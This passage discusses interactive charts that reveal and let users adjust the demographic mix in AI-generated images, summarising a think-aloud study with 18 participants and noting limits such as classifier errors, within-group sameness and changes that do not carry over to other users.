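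When ChatGPT rewrites a prompt using hidden instructions, the user may not know that OpenAI has chosen a mix of people, let alone what the mix is. Charts that show the mix and let users change it solve this problem. For example, a teacher who asked for pictures of Singaporeans could see that nearly all of them were Chinese and adjust the share of each group before printing a worksheet.

De Simone and colleagues asked 18 people with varied jobs and cultural backgrounds to think aloud while they used the tool. They found that it helped participants question the model's defaults and make pictures that reflected their own views. The study shows that people can use such charts, but not that the resulting pictures were more accurate. For example, a user who believes that all Singaporeans are Chinese could set the Chinese share to 100%.

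The charts also depend on software that often confuses some racial groups, and they don't show whether everyone in a group has the same face or clothes. Showing a gallery of the least similar pictures next to the charts would make this sameness easier to notice. Even then, a user's changes would apply only to their own pictures, and the next person to enter the same prompt would start from the old default.
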